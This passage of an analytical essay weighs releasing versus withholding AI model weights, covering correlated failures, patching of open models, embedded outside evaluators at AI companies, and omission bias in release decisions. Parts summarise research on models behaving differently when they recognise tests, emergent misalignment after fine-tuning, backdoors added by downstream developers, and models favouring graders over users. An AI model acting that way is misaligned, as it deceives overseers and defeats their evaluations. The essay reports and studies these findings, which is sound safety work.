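The reason models fail together matters when deciding whether to release weights. If every model misreads a patient's scan, the patient is harmed whether the scan was hard or the models shared a flaw. But if the scan was too hard for current AI, releasing another model would not have helped, so the harm is not a countervailing risk of withholding.

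### How much variety another model adds

Publishing a model reduces correlated failure only if people use it and it fails at different times from the models they would otherwise have used. Let $s_i$ be the share of users who rely on model $i$, and let $c$ be the correlation between the failures of different models. If everyone who uses the same model fails together, the average correlation between two users is roughly

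$$\bar r=\sum s_i^2+c\left(1-\sum s_i^2\right)$$

The sum of the squares of each model's share of users is the chance that two users picked at random rely on the same model. If 100 hospitals all share one model with a 1 percent chance of failure, the standard deviation of the number of hospitals affected is 10. It falls to 5 if they divide equally among four independent models with the same chance of failure, but only to 6.9 if the failures of those models have a correlation of 0.3. Even if every hospital had a different model, a correlation of 0.3 would keep it at 5.5, so four independent models can be safer than a hundred correlated ones.

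The formula also shows how publishing a model could make correlated failure worse. If four closed models each have a quarter of the users, the sum of the squared shares is 0.25. If a free open model then attracts 60 percent of users, leaving 10 percent for each of the others, the sum rises to 0.40. Companies might build thousands of products on the open model under different names, but any that keep the same flaw count as one model for that kind of failure.

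Organizations also have to weigh variety against accuracy. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which employers used AI models to rank candidates. The employers hired the best people when they used the latest model from each of five companies, even though those models' mistakes were more alike than those of randomly selected models. A hospital that chose a less accurate model just to differ from other hospitals might harm more patients in ordinary use than it saved in a rare shared failure.

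Developers might be able to reduce this conflict by training accurate models to make different mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies the theoretical limits of doing so. Competing companies have little reason to try, however, because a buyer can see a model's accuracy on a leaderboard but usually can't see how its failures overlap with those of other models.

### One repair or thousands

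A company that hosts a model can repair it for everyone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* recounts that OpenAI changed GPT-4o in April 2025, then returned to an earlier version after outside evaluation found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Central control let a single update spread the problem and a single decision end it. The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 likewise reached every user of that model at once.

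OpenAI could not have withdrawn its open model gpt-oss-120b in the same way. People were downloading it from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Open models also often pass through several developers in different countries. One of them can add a backdoor, a hidden instruction that makes the model misbehave when given a particular trigger, and later developers may build on the altered version. The original developer has no complete list of users to warn.

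Many models could have inherited a flaw. Besides the derivatives of Qwen and Llama, Brooks counted more than 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models. Nobody knows how many of these share a serious flaw, how many people use them, or how many their makers still maintain.

Publishing a fix may not be enough, as the Windows worms show. Slammer exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for six months. Geer and colleagues explain that some users did not know how to keep up with patches, while operators of critical systems avoided installing them casually for fear of breaking something. Open models could have the same problem. A small clinic might never hear about a new version, and a large hospital might delay installing it because staff would have to check the model's answers again.

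An invented example shows how variety and repair can conflict. In it, 100 hospitals use either one model or four models with 25 hospitals each, and each model has one serious flaw that takes 30 days to discover. A hosting company then repairs its model in a day. With an open model, 15 of the 25 hospitals install the repair after another 30 days, and the other 10 keep the flawed copy for a year after the discovery. The flaws in different models do not overlap in time.

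| | One hosted model | Four hosted models | Four open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Most hospitals with a flawed model at once** | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| **Total hospital-days with a flaw** | 3,100 | 3,100 | 19,400 |
| **Total harm if daily harm grows with the square of hospitals affected** | 310,000 | 77,500 | 284,000 |

If each day that a hospital is affected does equal harm, the open models are about six times worse than a single hosted model, because some hospitals do not install the repair promptly. If harm grows with the square of the number of hospitals affected, the open models do slightly better than the single hosted model. Four hosted models are best under either assumption, since they combine variety with quick repair. Open release looks more attractive if it is the only way to get several suppliers.

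If every hospital installed repairs within 30 days, the total for open models would fall to 6,000 hospital-days and the harm on the squared measure to 150,000. A service that recorded which models descend from which, warned their users and distributed tested repairs could therefore be more useful than another thousand derivatives.

The comparison also assumes that the hosting company is willing and able to repair the flaw. If the company denied the problem for a year, all 100 hospitals would have to live with the flaw or change suppliers. A hospital with its own copy could have the model retrained, even if the original developer refused to help or had gone out of business. It could also test an update before installing it. A hosting company can offer similar protection by giving an update to a few customers first and letting the others keep the old version for a while.

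Hedden and Raghavan add that a single shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because investigators can trace every outcome to it. With many algorithms, an unfair result may come from a complicated interaction among them. A shared algorithm has this advantage only if investigators have enough access to find the fault.

### What evidence would settle it

None of these studies compares the failures of people who use hosted models with the failures of people who run open ones. The leaderboard studies used models that are now well behind the best, and multiple-choice questions differ from the long tasks that people now give to AI agents. An analyst who wanted to decide which regime is worse would need four kinds of data:

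- **Use:** how many hospitals, banks and other organisations rely on each model, including which base model each derivative comes from.
- **Failures:** dated records of outages, successful attacks and serious mistakes under both regimes, showing which users each one affected.
- **Repairs:** how long each flaw remained in use after someone discovered it, and how many users never installed a repair.
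- **Damage:** how much more harm it does when many organisations fail together than when they fail on different days.

Better tests of the models would help as well. Kim and colleagues want leaderboards to track how much models' mistakes overlap, which would take little extra work because leaderboards already give many models the same questions. Goel and colleagues ask for answers to individual questions to be published with the overall scores. Jo and colleagues recommend including a wide range of models and checking whether the result holds under different assumptions about difficulty. Tests could also use questions whose answers become known later. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) does this with forecasts of real events on the website Metaculus, which leaves less room for dispute about which answers were wrong.

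Researchers might learn the most by tracking a flaw that affects both a hosted model and an open one, and counting how many users it harms on the worst day and how many still have it a month and a year later. It would strengthen the case for releasing weights if the open model's users were spread across versions without the flaw or repaired their copies quickly. If thousands of derivatives still had the flaw a year later, hosted models would look safer, provided that customers could choose among several that did not fail together.

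## Outside scrutiny with and without the weights

A developer can fix a flaw only after somebody finds it, and withholding a model's weights leaves fewer people able to look for flaws. The companies that signed the July 2026 open letter counted the many outside testers of open models as a safety benefit. In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI began trying a substitute, keeping the weights private but bringing a few outside evaluators into their offices. These evaluators can see things that nobody could learn by downloading the weights, but the companies control much of what the evaluators may publish.

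### What researchers can do with the weights

Someone who uses a hosted model normally sees only the text that goes in and the text that comes out. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors also need "white-box" access, which lets them examine and change the model's inner workings, and "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Publishing the weights gives everyone white-box access but not outside-the-box access.

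A researcher who has the weights can study a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. These may contain information that the answer leaves out, such as whether the model has classified its input as a test. The researcher can also alter the activations or retrain the model to find out what causes a behaviour. An auditor who suspects that a model plays down older patients' symptoms could look for the activations that represent age, suppress them and see whether the advice changes.

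Another advantage is that a downloaded model stays the same. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out that providers can change a hosted model without notice. If a second team then gets a different result, it may not be able to tell whether the first team made a mistake or the provider changed the model. Filters around a hosted model can also mislead testers about what the model itself would do.

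Researchers who have the weights don't need the developer's permission to run a test or publish the result. Testing a hosted model's safeguards often means asking the model for things that the provider's terms forbid, and the provider may close a researcher's account for it.

These freedoms are less useful to people without enough computing power. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running Llama 3.1 405B, one of the best open models at the start of 2025, at its original precision took at least \$300,000 worth of chips. Researchers can rent chips, and the smallest open models run on a personal computer, but far fewer people can study a large model closely than are allowed to download it.

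### Two findings from inside open models

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to some unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions. The researchers could run this experiment on a closed model because OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service, but they could not inspect GPT-4o's internals to find the cause.

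Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues looked for it in an open model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and published the results as *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice, adding very few new parameters so that there was little to search. They then compared the model's average activations $a$ when it gave harmful answers with those when it gave harmless ones:

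$$d=\bar a_{\text{harmful}}-\bar a_{\text{harmless}}$$

If $\hat d$ is this difference scaled to length 1, subtracting $(a\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d$ from the activations $a$ removes their component in that direction. Doing this while the model ran greatly reduced the harmful answers. It also worked on versions of Qwen that the team had fine-tuned on other kinds of bad advice, so different training data seemed to have caused much the same internal change. Nobody could do this through an ordinary service, because it requires reading and overwriting the activations.

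The other finding concerns models that behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Tim Hua, Andrew Qin and colleagues trained an open Nvidia model with 49 billion parameters to write type hints, which are optional notes in computer code, more often when it believed it was being tested. This habit was a harmless stand-in for behaving well only when tested.

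Hua and colleagues had computed a direction for "being tested" from the original model, before this training. When they used it to shift the activations towards "not being tested", the model wrote code as it would for a real user, even if the prompt contained a cue it had learned to associate with tests. An evaluator could use the same method to look for bad behaviour that a model hides during tests. But they had trained the habit into the model, so they could not establish whether the method would expose one that a model had developed on its own.

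Neither project needed a frontier model, but some research does. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* credits the release of DeepSeek-R1 with allowing independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Only research that would not happen without the release belongs in $C$, so the loss is largest when the withheld model would have been the best open model, or the only one with some new ability. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has weighed such gains against the deaths that open models might cause.

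### What the weights leave out

A downloaded model usually comes without its training data, which can make an important result hard to interpret. For example, filtering material on biological risks out of the training data has worked well in several studies, but OpenAI's researchers found one version of it ineffective in gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues, in *Open Technical Problems*, suspect that the details of the filtering matter. They add that comparison is difficult because developers often don't publish how much data they removed. The downloadable gpt-oss weights don't include that information.

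Outsiders also cannot learn from the weights how a company uses the model. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI systems secretly work against their developers, makes this point in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and many depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy. In Apollo's view, a test of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A researcher who downloads a model months later is even worse placed to catch such a problem.

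### From open models to closed ones

Open models are themselves products, so research on Qwen directly helps a hospital that uses it, while a hospital that uses Claude or GPT has to ask whether the results apply to its model too.

Some evidence suggests that explanations carry over from open models to closed ones. At about the same time as the Qwen study, OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that a few internal patterns in GPT-4o controlled the same harmful behaviour. Anthropic's staff suppressed internal signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised it was being tested, and found that it misbehaved somewhat more often in some cases. Neither study exactly repeated the work on open models, but the results point the same way. Both required private weights, so only the companies' own staff could do the work.

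Numbers measured on open models carry over to hosted models much less well. In Anthropic's tests, for instance, the techniques that usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Claude's. A team that finds an open model giving dangerous medical advice in 3 percent of conversations learns that this can happen, and perhaps how to detect it, but not how often a hosted model with different training and extra filters does the same.

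Some behaviour may also appear only in stronger models or at certain stages of training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. As training went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader would reward over what the user had asked for. Researchers can follow such a change only if they have copies of the model saved during training, and most developers of open models publish just the final version.

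Research on open models is therefore a good way to develop methods and discover what can go wrong, but someone has to examine a closed model itself to learn whether it has those problems.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this information and report reasoned conclusions.

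The six members of METR's team have desks and equipment from Anthropic. They have almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto publication but can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

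The first major report under these terms came three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from using AI to do the research. It published its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

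METR was allowed to disclose this, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside scientists therefore can't check the judgements they would be most likely to disagree on.

Anthropic had greater formal powers over an earlier review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed an August document for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing. The review was fairly light and based only on the document. When evaluators see more of a company's secrets, the company will want to remove more from what they write, so deeper access doesn't automatically give the public more evidence.

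British MPs soon ran into this limit. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Byrne replied the same day that commercial secrecy might justify keeping the material from the public but not from a committee that would treat it as confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026).

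Byrne seems right about that. A rival cannot use evidence it never sees, and a parliamentary committee can hire experts to read the evidence. Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak, but a report can leak without giving anyone a working copy of the model.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists four organisations, each with a different task.

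Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models covertly subvert their developers. METR will search for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures OpenAI's own tests may have missed. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar problems. Goodfire, which specialises in studying models' internal workings, will help monitor and debug training. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

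The assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI sees them first and can ask for redactions. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), the company also wants time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers often give software companies such a delay, which is reasonable when publishing a flaw would help attackers.

The detailed terms differ. Those for Transluce come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

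| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Internal tools, nearly on a par with Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks |
| **What the company can keep out** | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and any result about models used only inside OpenAI |
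| **What the evaluator can disclose about the limits** | Whether its findings depended on redacted evidence | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, a restriction that matters most for risks that arise before release. Transluce will send an unredacted version of its findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people above OpenAI's managers will see those results, but the public won't.

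Apollo has a different restriction. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer says a monitoring system was switched off for a week and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined, but it needs other evidence to report that the system was off.

Critics told NPR that all this falls well short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

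### Who can check the evaluators

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the companies to restrain them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that its office building also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also end its arrangement with METR at any time.

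METR's openness about the redactions is some evidence against the view that evaluators defer to developers. The objection that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access is harder to answer. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing by a leading British safety institute. A law could give evaluators a right of access, as bank supervisors have. Researchers who have downloaded a model don't need such a law, because nobody can take their copy away.

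In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR gives a further reason to publish the evidence along with the conclusion. The science of how people might lose control of AI is young, so competent investigators can look at the same facts and disagree. If they publish only a conclusion, outsiders can't tell a good investigation from a poor one, and a company could choose a friendly evaluator without anyone noticing. Cotra also thinks outside scientists would trade off safety and speed differently, because they gain less from going faster.

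By that standard, the November report on Anthropic gave outsiders much less than they needed. But such reports don't have to be heavily redacted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four companies, which gave METR their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, they had held back nothing important to its conclusions.

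### A few evaluators or many researchers

An invented example shows how a small group with deep access differs from a large one with only the weights. Suppose that four embedded teams each have a 30 percent chance of finding a certain flaw in a model, and that 100 outside teams would each have a 3 percent chance if they could download it. If all the teams work independently, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is

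$$1-0.7^4\approx 76\%\qquad\text{or}\qquad 1-0.97^{100}\approx 95\%$$

for the embedded and outside teams respectively. But outside teams often try the same methods. If the 100 are only as good as 20 independent teams, their chance falls to 46 percent. If the flaw is in the company's monitoring, they have no chance of finding it however many there are.

Embedded evaluators are therefore better placed to investigate the newest private models and the companies' own conduct, and publishing weights would be a poor substitute for their work. Developers benefit most from these evaluations because they learn about problems in time to fix them. Governments also benefit if they can see the evidence, but the public mostly has to take the evaluators' conclusions on trust.

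Scientists elsewhere gain much less. They can read the conclusions, but they can't repeat the experiments, test an explanation that the evaluators overlooked, or choose the questions. OpenAI's first assessments focus on whether models obey their developers during training and internal use. None of the four assessors is assigned to check whether a model misreads symptoms described in Swahili or gives worse advice to older patients. A hospital in Nairobi could investigate that with a downloaded model and publish whatever it found.

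Companies could narrow this difference without publishing weights. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in 2024 that technical, physical and legal safeguards could allow white-box audits with little risk of a leak. A developer could run experiments on its own servers for a hundred university teams, keep old versions available so others could repeat the work, and agree in advance to remove only defined secrets. The developer would pay for the computing, and would still decide who was admitted unless an independent body did. Such a service would recover much of the research lost by withholding weights, but neither company's embedded programme provides it.

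## Why harms of withholding may go uncounted

Suppose a hospital in Nairobi would have used a model's weights in a study that found faults. If the developer keeps the weights private, the study never happens and nobody reads about those faults. An assessment can easily leave out a loss like this. One possible reason is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting. Another is attributability, or how easily people can trace a harm to a particular decision and the person who made it. Either could make withholding look safer than it is. But the evidence for omission bias comes mostly from studies of vaccination decisions and hypothetical scenarios, and some harms of release are just as hard to see.

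### Vaccines and salad dressing

In the best-known experiment, Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, asked people to imagine that flu would kill 10 in every 10,000 unvaccinated children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child.

*Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports how much risk people would accept from a vaccine for a child whose risk of death without it is 10 in 10,000. A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept up to 9 deaths in 10,000, but most answers were well below that. Reluctant participants accepted about 5 on average, and some would accept no risk at all. Someone who stops at 5 would refuse a vaccine that kills 6 in 10,000, and so leave the child with the higher risk.

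The reluctance fell sharply when Ritov and Baron told participants that the children killed by the vaccine would have died of flu anyway. People seem to object partly to harming a child who would otherwise have lived. The same objection could apply to releasing a model, because criminals may use it to attack people other than those it protects.

In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) looked for the same distinction in everyday moral judgements. They told 57 students about John, a club tennis player who is about to meet the star Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows that Lendl is allergic to an ingredient in the club's salad dressing, and he wants Lendl to fall ill. In one ending John recommends the dressing, and in another Lendl orders it himself while John keeps quiet. Lendl falls ill in both.

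Thirty-seven students (65 percent) rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and only one rated it as more immoral. In a second story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or tells them nothing. Sixty-eight percent thought silence was less bad than lying, and nobody thought it was worse. Of the 26 students who rated John's silence as less immoral and gave a clear answer about causes, 22 said that he had done more to cause the illness when he spoke.

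Spranca and colleagues also asked 48 people to rate two medical options. Leaving an infection untreated carried a 20 percent chance of brain damage, and treating it carried a 15 percent chance. In 13 percent of comparisons, participants preferred the more dangerous option of doing nothing. When the researchers swapped the two risks, participants preferred the more dangerous treatment only 2 percent of the time. One person who chose inaction conceded that treatment was slightly safer, "but the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred". The preference for inaction was no weaker when participants imagined themselves as public health officials.

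Most people in these studies judged harmful silence more leniently than a harmful act, but far fewer would choose a worse outcome to avoid acting.

### How well the findings have held up

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, argued that the vaccine studies had not shown a general reluctance to vaccinate because they measured people's preferences in a misleading way. In their study of 103 students and 192 other adults, a clear majority of each group chose to vaccinate when the risks of the disease and the vaccine were balanced. Participants' choices seemed to depend on which bad outcome they expected to regret more, which led some to vaccinate and others to refuse.

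If Connolly and Reb are right, a developer could withhold a model because its executives dread reading about a cyberattack, or release it because they dread having held back medical research.

In *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, Baron and Ritov (2004) replied with new data that still showed omission bias. They accepted that some people have the opposite bias, towards action, but argued that omission bias is a concern even if only a substantial minority have it. They also concluded that the bias depends largely on whether a person causes harm directly or indirectly, and less on whether the person acts.

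Participants might also have judged acts and omissions differently only because they saw both side by side. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 Americans online and showed each person only one version of each story. Those who read about a harmful act still rated it as more immoral than others rated the omission, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations. If ratings are normally distributed, a gap of that size means that a random reader of the harmful act would give a harsher rating than a random reader of the omission about 62 percent of the time. However, participants thought John and the witness would regret staying silent slightly more than acting.

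*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 21 samples from 13 articles. The average effect was again 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. It was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. There was some sign that positive results were more likely to be published, but the effect remained after most corrections for this.

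There is fairly good evidence that people blame harmful acts more than harmful omissions, but weaker evidence that this leads them to make worse choices. Some of the weaker evidence does come from real behaviour. *Nudging Immunity* describes a study by DiBonaventura and Chapman in which adults who showed more omission bias in a hypothetical case were less likely to take a free flu vaccine.

*The omission strategy* (DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban, 2011) proposes that people choose omissions because others will judge them less harshly for it. If so, a company's managers could privately give the harms of withholding a model the same weight as the harms of releasing it, and still withhold it because they expect more criticism for releasing it.

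### What the bias would do to a release decision

None of these experiments involved publishing an AI model, but other writers have extended the idea to new technology by analogy. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* suggests that people will give too much weight to the harm of introducing drugs that improve concentration. They may worry about the drugs disturbing doctors' sleep but forget the patients whom a more alert doctor would have helped.

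The vaccine answers give a rough idea of how much such a bias could matter. A parent who will accept at most 5 deaths from the vaccine to avoid 10 from flu is counting each vaccine death twice. Let $k$ be the number of times more heavily a decision-maker counts harm from release than harm from withholding. Leaving out ancillary benefits, the decision-maker will withhold when

$$kT > C + F$$

where $T$ is the misuse that withholding prevents, $C$ is the countervailing risks and $F$ is the forgone benefits. Say that $T$ is 20 and $C+F$ is 30, so that publishing is better by 10. Anyone whose $k$ is above 1.5 will withhold anyway, and the reluctant parents had an average of about 2.

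The value of $k$ may be smaller for model weights. A parent who has a child vaccinated directly exposes the child to the vaccine's risks, whereas a developer that publishes a model harms a hospital only if a criminal then uses the model to attack it. If Baron and Ritov are right that directness matters most, the criminal's involvement should weaken the bias.

Which choice counts as an omission also depends on who is deciding. A company that normally keeps its weights private acts when it publishes them. Z.AI normally publishes its weights, so it had to explain its two-week delay of GLM-5.3. A government acts when it bans open weights, and leaving them legal is the omission. Omission bias could therefore make a company that normally keeps its weights private too slow to publish a useful model, and a government too slow to ban a dangerous one.

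Nobody seems to have tested whether the default affects decisions about releasing model weights. Researchers could give staff at AI companies the same forecasts of harm and vary only whether the weights stay private unless someone publishes them or go public on a set date unless someone stops the release. Earlier work suggests that the default would matter. Baron and Ritov describe a 1992 study in which people usually preferred to keep things as they were, but favoured change when keeping things the same required action.

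The closest evidence from AI is *OMIT the Action* (2026), which tested eight language models and found omission bias in all of them, though its size varied a lot. Prompting a model to consider moral principles before it answered yes or no could reduce the bias. The bias would matter if a developer asked a model for advice about a release, but the finding is weak evidence of how the developer's staff would decide on their own.

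### Harms without a culprit

In the tennis story, everyone knows that Lendl would have stayed well if John had warned him. Spranca and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, people are rarely told what would have happened if someone had acted. Even a decision-maker with no omission bias could therefore miss the harm of not acting.

Harms of withholding can go uncounted in drug regulation. If a regulator approves a bad drug that kills 100 patients, doctors can link the deaths to the drug, and the families can find out who approved it. If the regulator instead delays a good drug for a year, perhaps 1,000 people die whom it would have saved. Their doctors record the disease as the cause of death, and no family can tell whether the drug would have saved their relative. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to be slow. The law can also discourage companies from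 releasing drugs. Baron and Ritov noted in 1994 that drug companies were liable for harm from even well-made compulsory vaccines, but not for harm from failing to produce a vaccine.

A released model can be traced to its maker, as a bad drug can, because it has a name, a publisher and a release date. If investigators find a copy of GLM-5.3 on a criminal's computer, the copy physically connects the release to the crime, and reporters know which company to call. *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment norms* notes that an act can have this kind of physical connection to its outcome while an omission cannot, and that people prefer to punish whoever they think caused the harm.

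The harms of withholding, like those of delaying a drug, are hard to trace to particular victims. If a biologist misses a cure because she could not adapt a private model, nobody can identify the patients it would have helped. A hospital may know that criminals broke into its network, but not that a volunteer with the right model would have found the flaw a month earlier. Hugging Face's trouble with its break-in is a rare exception, because its staff saw the closed models refuse their requests and published an account of it.

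Tracing can also exaggerate the harm of release. In the earlier invented example, publishing the weights raised the harm from misuse from 80 units to 100. If investigators traced 30 units to the published model, the public could blame the developer for all 30, although 10 would have happened anyway. Withholding caused 15 units of countervailing harm and lost benefits, but people might not trace any of them to the developer.

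Unequal tracing affects a decision the same way as omission bias. If people trace half of the harm from release to the developer but only a tenth of the harm from withholding, a developer that wants to avoid blame will behave as if $k$ were 5. Someone with omission bias might correct it by thinking harder about the known consequences, but a blame-avoiding company needs somebody to record the consequences that go untraced, for example by logging the access requests it rejects and asking the applicants a year later what they had been unable to do.

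### A principle instead of an error

The analysis above treats any $k$ above 1 as a mistake. Many ethicists would disagree, because they hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. If they are right, a developer may be right to demand more than a small net benefit before it publishes a model that will help someone commit a crime.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out the dispute over whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. In a pair of cases by James Rachels, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath, while Jones plans to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thought Jones was no better than Smith, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Shelly Kagan objected that a factor can matter in some cases without mattering in all of them. Warren Quinn argued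 that it takes a stronger reason to justify killing someone than to justify letting someone die, even if the two are equally bad when unjustified.

Spranca and colleagues call their result a bias because they assume that the distinction between acts and omissions has no moral weight when intentions and consequences are the same. *Nudging Immunity* accepts that people may still hold such preferences after careful reflection. Parents' reluctance in the vaccine study is easier to interpret as an error, since the same child faces both risks and the parent isn't sacrificing one child for another. A developer's reluctance to publish its weights is easier to defend, because publishing them may protect one hospital and expose a different one.

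But the principle does not simply favour withholding, because the distinction between doing and allowing harm does not always match the one between acting and not acting. In the encyclopedia's example, an actor who ruins a performance by not turning up arguably does harm through inaction. A provider that takes a hospital's money and then lets its service fail seems similar. By contrast, a developer that never gave a biologist its weights seems only to have allowed the loss. Publishing is also hard to classify, since the developer supplies a tool and somebody else does the harm.

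The principle also makes it harder for a developer to excuse a release by saying that others would have published a similar model. The encyclopedia discusses Frances Howard-Snyder's example of an SS officer who tortures someone to death. If he had stayed at home, a colleague would have done the same thing at the same time, yet the officer still killed the victim. A developer is far less directly involved than the officer, but someone who accepts the principle could agree that a release adds almost no marginal risk and still object to it.

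The good that a model does may not cancel the harm that its developer helps to cause. *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025) cites an argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that doing good lacks the special moral weight of doing harm. On that view, an attack that the developer helped to cause weighs more than one it helped to stop.

Someone who accepts all of this has a reason to set $k$ above 1, but not to leave out $C$ and $F$. Unless the rule against doing harm is absolute, large enough benefits can justify a release, and nobody can tell whether they are large enough without estimating them. In the example above, a person with a $k$ of 1.2 should publish and a person with a $k$ of 2 should not, but both could see that they disagree about ethics and not about the number of attacks.

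### Release has hidden harms too

Attacks can seldom be traced to a particular model, even though published models have named publishers. Someone who loses their savings to a fraudulent phone call will rarely find out whether an AI wrote the script, let alone which one, and developers have no record of how downloaded copies of their models are used.

For ordinary fraud, then, people may trace a smaller share of the harm from release than of the harm from withholding. Suppose they trace 5 percent of the harm from release and 10 percent of the harm from withholding, so that $k$ is 0.5. If $T$ is 50 and $C+F$ is 30, withholding is better by 20, but a developer that cares only about blame will release the weights.

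A company also can't lose more than it owns, so if a pandemic did \$10 trillion of damage, the model's publisher would pay only a small part of that, even if investigators proved the connection. The argument that blame makes developers too cautious is therefore most convincing for a large, visible attack that somebody traces to a particular model, and much less convincing for thousands of small frauds or for the catastrophe that people who favour withholding fear most.

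The benefits of open models are not always overlooked. Nobody speaks for the patients a delayed drug would have saved, but the signatories of the July letter spoke for open models, and many of them stood to make or save money from those models. Publishers can also advertise download counts, though someone may download a model just to try it and delete it the next day. Companies that withhold models publicise their successes too, as Anthropic did with the 10,000 vulnerabilities found through Project Glasswing.

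An estimate of $F$ can therefore be too high for some benefits and too low for others. A start-up that would save money by using an open model has a good reason to write to the president, but a biologist can't write about a discovery she doesn't know she would have made.

### Reversing the question

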